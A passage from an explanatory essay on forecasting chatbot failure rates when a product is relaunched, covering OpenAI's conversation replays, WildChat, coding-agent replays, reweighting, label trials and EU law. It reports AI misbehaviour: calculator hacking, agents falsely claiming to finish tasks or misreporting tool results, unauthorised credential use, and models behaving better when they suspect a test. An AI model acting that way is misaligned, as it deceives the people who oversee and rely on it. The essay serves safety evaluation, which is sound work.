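The simulator's faults also limit what the comparison can detect. If the simulator suppresses a behaviour almost completely, replaying different conversations will barely change the result. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 is only three or four responses if it came from the study's roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, which is too few to show whether requests that lead to calculator hacking had become more common.

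The simulator has since improved. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations to GPT-5.5, which isolates the simulator's error. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. As the simulator's error shrinks, changes in the conversations will account for more of the remaining error.

OpenAI now also compares one simulation with another. It replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations to both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so that any bias affecting both models equally would cancel out. This is a good way to learn which model is safer on the requests GPT-5.5 received, but it can't reveal whether GPT-5.6 Sol would receive different requests.

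Absolute rates are still unreliable. In April 2026, OpenAI forecast about 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. In the later card, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol but found no significant difference in harassment between the two models when it ran both through the newer simulator. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts after release because it had changed the simulator too much.

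### One product over eight months

The error split covers two models that OpenAI released a few months apart in the same product. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 conversations began on 12 March. The version number changed, but ChatGPT was still a general assistant with the same name and much the same users. The study therefore tests what happens to requests when a company changes the model but presents the product in mostly the same way, which is nearly the reverse of relabelling an unchanged model.

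The conversations also exclude some of the settings where unusual requests are most likely. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out conversations with attached files and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. They also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's programming interface, and its coding agent, Codex.

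Someone planning to ask for something forbidden has an obvious reason to use a Temporary Chat or opt out of data sharing. Excluding these conversations doesn't make the reported accuracy wrong, because the researchers applied the same filters to the forecasts and the outcomes. But harmful requests may have changed by more than 2.5-fold in the parts of ChatGPT that the study didn't cover.

For the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during one model's deployment than between models. This reversed above the 75th percentile, so the largest changes tended to come with new models. Chance probably caused some of the week-to-week variation. The GPT-5 sample has about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks, or roughly 14,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 conversations would appear once or twice in a typical week, and could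 easily go from none to three without any change in the underlying rate. The rates for common behaviours are much more reliable.

Williams and colleagues suggest using only the most recent conversations for future forecasts, which seems sensible if the weekly variation is partly real. Because failure rates vary from week to week, a company that relaunches its chatbot under a new name and sees a failure rate double the following week should first check how often that rate had doubled before the relaunch. For rare behaviours, it may have doubled several times.

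### The cost of using another product's conversations

Outside evaluators can't replay ChatGPT's private logs, so OpenAI tested whether they could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free, anonymous chat service. It replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, graded the responses, and compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost when one product's failures are forecast from another product's requests.

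The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when Williams and colleagues used recent ChatGPT conversations. This is a modest loss of accuracy, considering that the WildChat conversations were two to three years old. About two thirds of them have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Replaying WildChat also predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

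In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. So an outsider could use WildChat to tell a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses from one that occurs once in 100,000, but often couldn't tell whether a rate had doubled.

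Replaying old conversations can easily reveal a model's new failures, as long as those conversations include the kinds of requests that trigger them. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the WildChat replays about as often as in ChatGPT, although the models in the original WildChat conversations predate the problem. The requests that trigger it are presumably ordinary enough to appear in any large set of chats.

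Errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger on six categories than on the others. Sheahan and Carroll associate these six with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out tasks in several steps. The six include misreporting what a tool returned and falsely claiming to have finished a task. WildChat has few conversations of this kind because its users had a plain chat window.

The 37-fold figure probably exaggerates the typical loss of accuracy. Sheahan and Carroll also report an average error of 3.6-fold across all eight misalignment categories, six of which are the agentic ones, so the two numbers can't both be ordinary averages of the same errors. Most likely, a few very large errors dominate the 37-fold figure, and the 3.6-fold figure is a kind of average that limits their influence. Either way, accuracy clearly falls, and an evaluator shouldn't use chat conversations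 to forecast how often an agent will misreport its work.

WildChat differs from today's ChatGPT in its age, cost, users and tools as well as its name, so these errors don't measure the effect of presentation alone. They may also be smaller than the errors for a product with a very different character, because WildChat's page offered a general assistant, as ChatGPT does. Conversations from a companion app or a roleplay site would be a harder test, and a more relevant one for a company about to add a persona.

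Borrowed conversations seem to work better for comparing models than for predicting how often they will misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents difficult conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models in both rankings, the two methods put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order.

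This agreement is striking because the two sets of prompts are so different. It fits the point that comparing models requires weaker assumptions about $p$ than predicting harm does. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure whether ordinary chats contain a signal about serious misbehaviour, or whether Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary failures. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although using an older OpenAI model as the judge hardly changed the order.

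### Replaying the work of coding agents

Coding agents are harder to replay because their behaviour depends on files and services that may have changed since the original conversation. To address this, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools. In an early version, a judge comparing a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the researchers gave the imitating model a copy of the original code, the original session, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

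OpenAI's forecasts for coding agents use its own employees' sessions. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes replaying 54,218 tasks to GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as using credentials without permission, in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's. OpenAI cautions that these results are better evidence of risk inside the company than of safety outside it, because employees and customers use the agent differently.

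These replays also weaken one of the method's main attractions, that models seldom recognise a replay as a test. In the ChatGPT study, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests. But in the coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from several models, so some of the gap may reflect Astra's greater tendency to think about testing. A reply under Williams and colleagues' forum post about the study suggests that tools returning errors or unexpectedly changed files could also make a model suspect a test.

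Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model showed awareness of being tested. The comparison therefore seems fairly reliable, but Astra's measured rate of serious flags may be too low if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

### Requests that the old conversations don't contain

Replay has a more basic limit when a company changes how it presents a product. Suppose the company in the earlier example had replayed its old conversations before relaunching its chatbot. Even a perfect simulator would have forecast the old failure rate, and the change in requests alone would have put that forecast off by a factor of 11, far more than the factor of 2.5 found for ChatGPT. Replaying more of the old conversations would have made the forecast more precise but would not have corrected this error.

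Williams and colleagues say their results don't show robustness to sudden jumps in what a model can do. OpenAI lists major product changes as one reason past conversations may not match future ones. For example, xAI's traffic on OpenRouter was mostly about code in October 2025, so replaying it would have missed the shift towards roleplay and other uses in late November.

Replays can also miss adversarial probing, even without a new label. Old conversations contain the tricks that people tried on the old model. A new model may resist all of them, perhaps because its developer trained it to, and so look very safe in a replay. After the release, users will look for new tricks, which the replay can't include. Forecasts of disallowed content would then tend to be too low, as they were for GPT-5.4, although a biased simulator could also cause this. The 5.4→5.4 replay can separate these explanations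 because it includes whatever new tricks people had found by then.

Replaying only one response also misses what users do after a refusal. If the new model refuses, the replay ends, but a real user might reword the request ten times. Simulating more turns made little difference in OpenAI's preliminary experiments, which probably consisted mostly of ordinary conversations. More turns could matter much more for users who expect an "unfiltered" assistant and treat a refusal as something to get around.

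Finally, some requests may be too rare in the old product to appear in a sample of its conversations. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Suppose a kind of sexual roleplay comes up once in 10 million conversations with a plain assistant. A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. If a companion persona made it a thousand times more common, a product with 10 million conversations a day would go from one such conversation a day to a thousand.

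## Evaluating a product before its presentation changes

Before a relaunch, a company can work out how far requests would have to change for the product to become unacceptable, and it can try the new presentation on some users. The less expensive methods rework data from existing conversations, so they depend on a guess about the new requests. Trials and staged releases let the company observe some of those requests, but they expose real people to the change.

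### Reporting failure rates by group

An overall failure rate describes one mix of requests, and a reader who expects a different mix can't convert it. If the evaluator also publishes a rate for each type of request or user, the reader can multiply each rate by its expected share and add up the results. In this invented example, two companies use the same model:

| Type of request | Failures per 100,000 | Share in a plain assistant | Share in a companion app |
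|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 1 | 99% | 58% |
| Romantic role-play | 40 | 0.5% | 40% |
| Probing | 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| **Overall failures per 100,000** | | **11** | **57** |

Neither company has to repeat the tests. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) similarly reports three components of reliability separately for AI models that grade safety tests, so that people can change the weights without rerunning anything. Those weights reflect how serious different errors are, not shares of traffic, so this is only an analogy.

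The published rates have to come from typical examples of each type. System cards already break results down by policy area, but mostly for difficult prompts. Multiplying the failure rate on hard harassment prompts by the share of requests that involve harassment would overstate how often such failures occur.

The failure rate within a group can also change. In the earlier relaunch example, more persistent users raised the failure rate of probes from 2% to 4%, so anyone relying on a published 2% would have underestimated the risk by half. Separate rates for first attempts and for retries after a refusal would show some of this change. A product with a teen version also needs rates by age, because some answers break the policy only when the user is a minor.

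Evaluators need a separate sample for each extra group of requests, and the groups with the lowest failure rates need the largest samples. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 100,000 everyday requests leads to a failure, evaluators need about 300,000 responses with no failures.

### Reweighting old requests

A company that has graded the responses to a sample of old requests can make the sample resemble the traffic it expects. It gives each request a weight equal to its expected new frequency divided by its old one:

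$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

The forecast is the weighted share of responses that fail. The company can also make this forecast with deployment simulation, by weighting the replayed conversations in the same way.

Suppose the sample has 100,000 requests, of which 0.5% are probes, and the company wants to prepare for a label so provocative that 30% of requests would be probes. Each of the 500 probes gets a weight of 0.30/0.005 = 60. Each of the other 99,500 requests gets 0.70/0.995, or about 0.7035. A few requests now count for a great deal, which makes the forecast less precise. Statisticians summarise the loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted requests that would give the same precision:

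$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{100{,}000^2}{500 \times 60^2 + 99{,}500 \times 0.7035^2} \approx 5{,}400$$

Preparing for 3% probing instead would leave an effective sample of about 89,000, so reweighting copes well with moderate changes.

Even 5,400 is too high, because the formula doesn't account for where the failures are. If 2% of probes succeed, the sample contains about ten successful probes, and almost the entire forecast depends on them. The forecast is about 600 failures per 100,000 requests, but with so few successful probes, the 95% interval runs from about 290 to 1,100. A fresh sample of only about 1,700 requests from the new traffic would give an equally precise estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) similarly warns that reweighting a model's outputs gives a high-variance estimate if a few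 failures carry most of the weight.

A company with large logs can mostly fix this by grading more probes. If a product receives 10 million requests a day and 0.5% of them are probes, that is 50,000 probes a day. Grading 5,000 of them would narrow the interval to about 490 to 730. The company would need a detector that reliably finds probes, including polite ones, or the extra sample would contain only obvious attacks.

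Grading more of the old traffic doesn't help with a kind of request that never appeared in it. The old frequency of such requests is zero, so their weight is undefined, and in practice the calculation leaves them out. If they made up 10% of the new traffic and the model failed on 1% of them, the forecast would miss 100 failures per 100,000 requests without looking any less precise.

The evaluator therefore has to estimate the share of wholly new requests separately and test the model on substitutes for them, such as handwritten prompts, simulated users or conversations from a similar product. Reweighting also assumes that future probes will be more common but otherwise similar to past ones, which is doubtful if the new label attracts people who try different tricks.

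### How much probing a product can tolerate

Nobody can confidently predict whether probing requests will make up 1% or 30% of the total under a new label. An evaluator can instead calculate the share at which the product would exceed an agreed limit, then judge how plausible that share is.

Let $T$ be the highest tolerated failure rate, $r_o$ the failure rate on ordinary requests, and $r_p$ the failure rate on probes. If a share $s$ of requests are probes, the overall rate is $s r_p + (1-s) r_o$. Setting this equal to $T$ and solving for $s$ gives the tipping share:

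$$s^* = \frac{T - r_o}{r_p - r_o}$$

If a product fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and 2% of probing requests (2,000 per 100,000), it reaches a limit of 50 failures per 100,000 when probing requests make up 49/1,999, or about 2.5%, of all requests.

| Tolerated failures per 100,000 | Share of probes that succeed | Tipping share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 2% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 4% | 1.2% |
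| 100 | 2% | 5.0% |

A product that starts at 0.5% probing has room for almost a fivefold increase. When OpenAI replaced one ChatGPT model with another, changes in conversations altered its failure forecasts by at most about 2.5-fold in any category. That margin would therefore probably be enough for an ordinary model update, but not for the sixfold rise in the earlier relaunch example.

The result depends heavily on $r_p$, which is often uncertain. Ten successes in 500 probes are consistent with a success rate from about 1% to 3.6%, which puts the tipping share $s^*$ between about 1.3% and 5.1%. A new label could also raise both $s$ and $r_p$ by attracting more skilled or persistent people, and the product would then reach the limit sooner. A careful evaluator would calculate $s^*$ with a pessimistic estimate of $r_p$.

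Choosing $T$ requires a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, which can't be made from statistics alone. A single limit for all failures would count an insult and instructions for a weapon as equally bad, so serious categories need their own limits. A limit on the failure rate also allows more failures per day as use of the product grows, so a company with a fixed number of reviewers should limit daily failures as well.

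### Randomised label trials

A developer can find out whether probing is likely to approach the tipping share by showing the new label to a random half of existing users and changing nothing else. The main outcome is the share of users in each group who probe, so one user who makes hundreds of attempts can't dominate the result.

To detect a rise from $p_1 = 0.5\%$ of users to $p_2 = 1\%$, with an 80% chance of success and a 5% two-sided test, each arm needs

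$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} \approx 4{,}700 \text{ users}$$

That is a small experiment for a product with millions of users. If probing turned out to be 0.5% in both arms, the trial would also rule out a rise to more than about 0.8%, at 95% confidence. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the users who never probed would increase the required size to about 11,000 people per arm.

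The tipping share is a share of requests, so the company also has to record how many attempts each person makes. If every user sends 100 requests a month and half of each prober's requests are probes, then probes making up 2.5% of requests come from about 5% of users. The detector should also flag harmful requests that are stated plainly, since a permissive label may lead people to stop disguising them.

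The ethical problems with such a trial are harder to solve than the statistical ones. A provocative label might lead some people to make requests that harm others, such as sexual images of a classmate, and those victims never agreed to the trial. The company can reduce the risk by excluding minors, blocking harmful outputs in both arms and agreeing in advance when to stop. But extra blocking means more refusals, which affect what users try next, so the trial would measure first attempts fairly well but later attempts less well.

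Keeping the rules fixed can also make a label false. If an "unfiltered" assistant refuses everything the standard one refuses, the company is misleading its users, who may react to being misled as well as to the label. A milder label that is true of the assistant in both arms avoids this problem, but testing it may not reveal much about the effect of "unfiltered".

Asking for consent creates another difficulty, because people may react differently to a label if they know researchers are studying their reaction. *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of definitions for the EU's AI Act, defines informed consent to real-world testing as requiring that people be told everything relevant to their decision to take part. The definition applies to tests of whether a system meets the Act's requirements, so it probably doesn't cover an ordinary trial of two labels on a released chatbot. A company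 could still ask users to join product tests in general, let them leave at any time, and explain the comparison afterwards. The volunteers might probe the chatbot more or less than other users would, but randomly assigning the labels among them would keep the comparison fair.

Users may also copy requests from people in the other arm, which would make the measured difference too small. Assigning whole schools, workplaces or cities to one label reduces this spillover but requires more people. If groups have 100 members and about 1% of the variation in probing is between groups, the required sample roughly doubles, to about 9,300 users per arm.

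Companies usually run short trials quietly, with no advertising campaign and few journalists writing about the label, so these trials miss most publicity. Users also have little time to find and share jailbreaks. But novelty could make the first week unusually active, as it did in the contest to trick a payment agent. A two-week result could therefore be too low or too high as a forecast for the following year.

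### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the company shows the new presentation to a small share of users, monitors what happens, and expands only if probing and failures stay below limits it set beforehand. This works best when the company picks the early users at random and keeps a similar group on the old presentation. Without that comparison, the company could mistake a normal weekly fluctuation for an effect of the new presentation. People who sign up for early access are easy to recruit but probably unrepresentative, since enthusiasts like to test new things.

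A small rollout stage can reveal a large change quickly. If 1% of a product's 10 million daily requests come through the new presentation, a rise in probing from 0.5% to 3% would increase probes from 500 to 3,000 a day. With the failure rates from the relaunch example, failures would rise from 11 to 61 a day. Automated graders that checked every response could detect the increase within a day. If people graded a random 1,000 responses a day instead, they would need about 11 days to have an 80% chance of detecting it, even if the company knew the old failure rate exactly.

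An evaluation is of little use if the company cannot act on what it finds. Grok posted fourteen times as many images on X in one nine-day period as in the nine days before it, and the first restriction came only at the end of that period. Before a rollout, a company should decide who has the authority to stop it, including over a holiday, and should test that the mode can be turned off.

The timing of publicity also affects what a staged relaunch shows. If the company announces the relaunch to everyone at the start, people outside the first stage may probe the old version or look for ways to access the new one. If it leaves the advertising until the end, the early stages will look safer than the full release. Advertising in one region at a time would show the effect of publicity before it reached every user, although some people in other regions would still read the news online.

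Withdrawing the label may not undo its effects. People who discovered a working trick during the first stage will still know it, and some who came for an "unfiltered" assistant may stay and try to make the product behave that way. Releasing in stages limits how many people see the label at first, but the company still learns about some failures by letting them happen.

### Estimating rare failures

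Some failures are too rare for ordinary testing to catch but common enough to matter in a large product. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) that a model with a million queries a day and a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each would produce about one harmful output a day.

Researchers can estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a prompt by reweighting the model's answers instead of the users' requests. They first adjust the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They sample answers from this version, and an automatic judge marks which are harmful. Each harmful answer is weighted by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The estimate is the average weight across all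 sampled answers, with harmless answers counted as zero.

This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Estimating the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses took about 500 samples, although 500 ordinary responses would usually contain no such failure.

In one study, researchers gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, to small open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A label that makes people press "regenerate" more often could therefore expose failures that a one-answer test misses.

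The researchers also found that some rewordings of a request changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had another model rewrite each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. When Microsoft's Phi-4 was asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million. The worst rewrite, which asked how to spread "xenophobic beliefs" most "potently", had a 19% chance. That was the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording would matter less. Still, if a new persona led people to phrase the same requests differently, even precise estimates based on the old wording could be badly wrong.

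Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case over many requests. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose chance of a harmful answer is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Suppose one request in 10,000 has more than an even chance of producing harm. Among 10,000 requests, the chance of at least one like this is about 63%. If a relaunch made these requests three times as common, the chance would rise to about 95%. The researchers' forecasts worked well on requests they had set aside, but those came from the same collection of rewrites, so the test didn't cover the change in the kind of request that a relaunch might bring.

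Angell and colleagues' method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models. They tested it only on single-turn requests and on models that don't reason before answering. They suggest building a model of ordinary users' prompts and estimating failures from it, which would bring the method closer to forecasting a real product's failures.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* strengthens a fine-tuned model's tendency to fail until failures are common, then extrapolates back to the original strength along a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In one illustration, 124 of 1,024 responses from the strengthened model were failures. The extrapolation is wrong if the actual relationship is not linear on that scale, so the paper also reports a reweighted estimate as a check, though this can miss failures that the strengthened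 model seldom produces.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on the kinds of test question where failures cluster, then reweights the results to estimate the overall error rate. It also includes questions from the original distribution to limit the weights. If a tenth of the sample comes from that distribution, no weight can exceed ten. A safety evaluator could mix probes with ordinary requests and reweight the results in the same way.

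A new mode may also change what counts as a failure. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shows that a sampling method perfectly tuned to one definition of harm may have no chance of sampling the kinds of harm a new definition adds. A company that tuned its tests to an adult assistant could get an estimate of zero for failures that matter only in a teen version. With the paper's own method, evaluators can reuse old samples when the definition changes, but they still need a new estimate of how often people will make each request.

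### Choosing a model from one set of tests

A company preparing a relaunch may also want to pick the safest model for it. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) measured how well such a choice carries over to new kinds of request. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests from HELM Safety, a public benchmark. They divided the requests into five parts and picked the model that did the least harm on four of them. They then measured how much more often that model did harm on the fifth part than the safest model there.

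When they divided the requests at random, the loss was 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points, depending on how many models they chose from. When the fifth part contained whole categories missing from the other four, the loss was 4.5 to 11.3 points. So a model that looks safest on today's requests may be a poor choice for a product that will receive different ones.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Two AI judges graded the benchmark, and the 11.3-point figure counts a response as harmful if either judge did. Using only the GPT judge reduces it to 1.2 points. Leaving out one category, copyright, also cut the gap between the two kinds of division from 4.1 to 1.1 points for choices between two models. Results from only three of the seven sets of safety tests passed the statistical test that the researchers had fixed in advance, partly because some models had no failures on several of the others.

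The direction of the result is plausible, and the procedure is easy to copy. A company planning a companion mode could choose a model using every category except sexual content and emotional reliance, then check how it performs on those two. If the model does badly on them, the company's existing tests are a poor guide to the new mode. The company should also check for over-refusal, because the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

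### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the use described in "promotional or sales materials and statements". It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. A "substantial modification" includes an unplanned change after release that alters the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed, so a new advertising campaign could in principle count as one even if the model stayed the same.

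That definition matters mainly for systems the Act classes as high-risk, which most general chatbots probably aren't. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) also postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Most high-risk systems released before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A new name or advertisement alone probably wouldn't count as a significant design change.

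The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that makes child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A provider breaks the ban if making such material is the system's intended purpose, so advertising an image tool for undressing real people would be strong evidence of a breach. A provider also breaks the ban if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design or user-facing functions and the safeguards are inadequate. Providers therefore have to consider what people will ask for, though the ban doesn't require them to forecast how often people will ask for it.

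The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, comes closer to requiring an evaluation before a relaunch. According to Rijo's *Explaining systemic risk* (2026), the largest platforms must assess the risks that arise from how their services are built and used, and must assess a new feature before deploying it if it would have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission opened a case against X over Grok on 26 January 2026 and says it will examine whether X sent it such an assessment before adding Grok's features (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

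On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a potential risk. One had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as low-risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission hasn't yet decided whether X broke the law.

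A separate case suggests that the Commission expects platforms to consider how likely a harm is, as well as whether it could happen. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) includes the criticism that Meta didn't properly assess the severity and probability of scam advertisements. Meta can still respond, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a chatbot, the probability of harm depends on what people ask, so a list of the model's weaknesses might not meet the same standard.

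These duties now apply to ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, reports that the EU designated it on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply. If OpenAI revived its adult mode, it would probably have to assess the mode before launching it in the EU. It is less clear whether a new name or advertising campaign would trigger the same duty, because the Grok case concerns new features.
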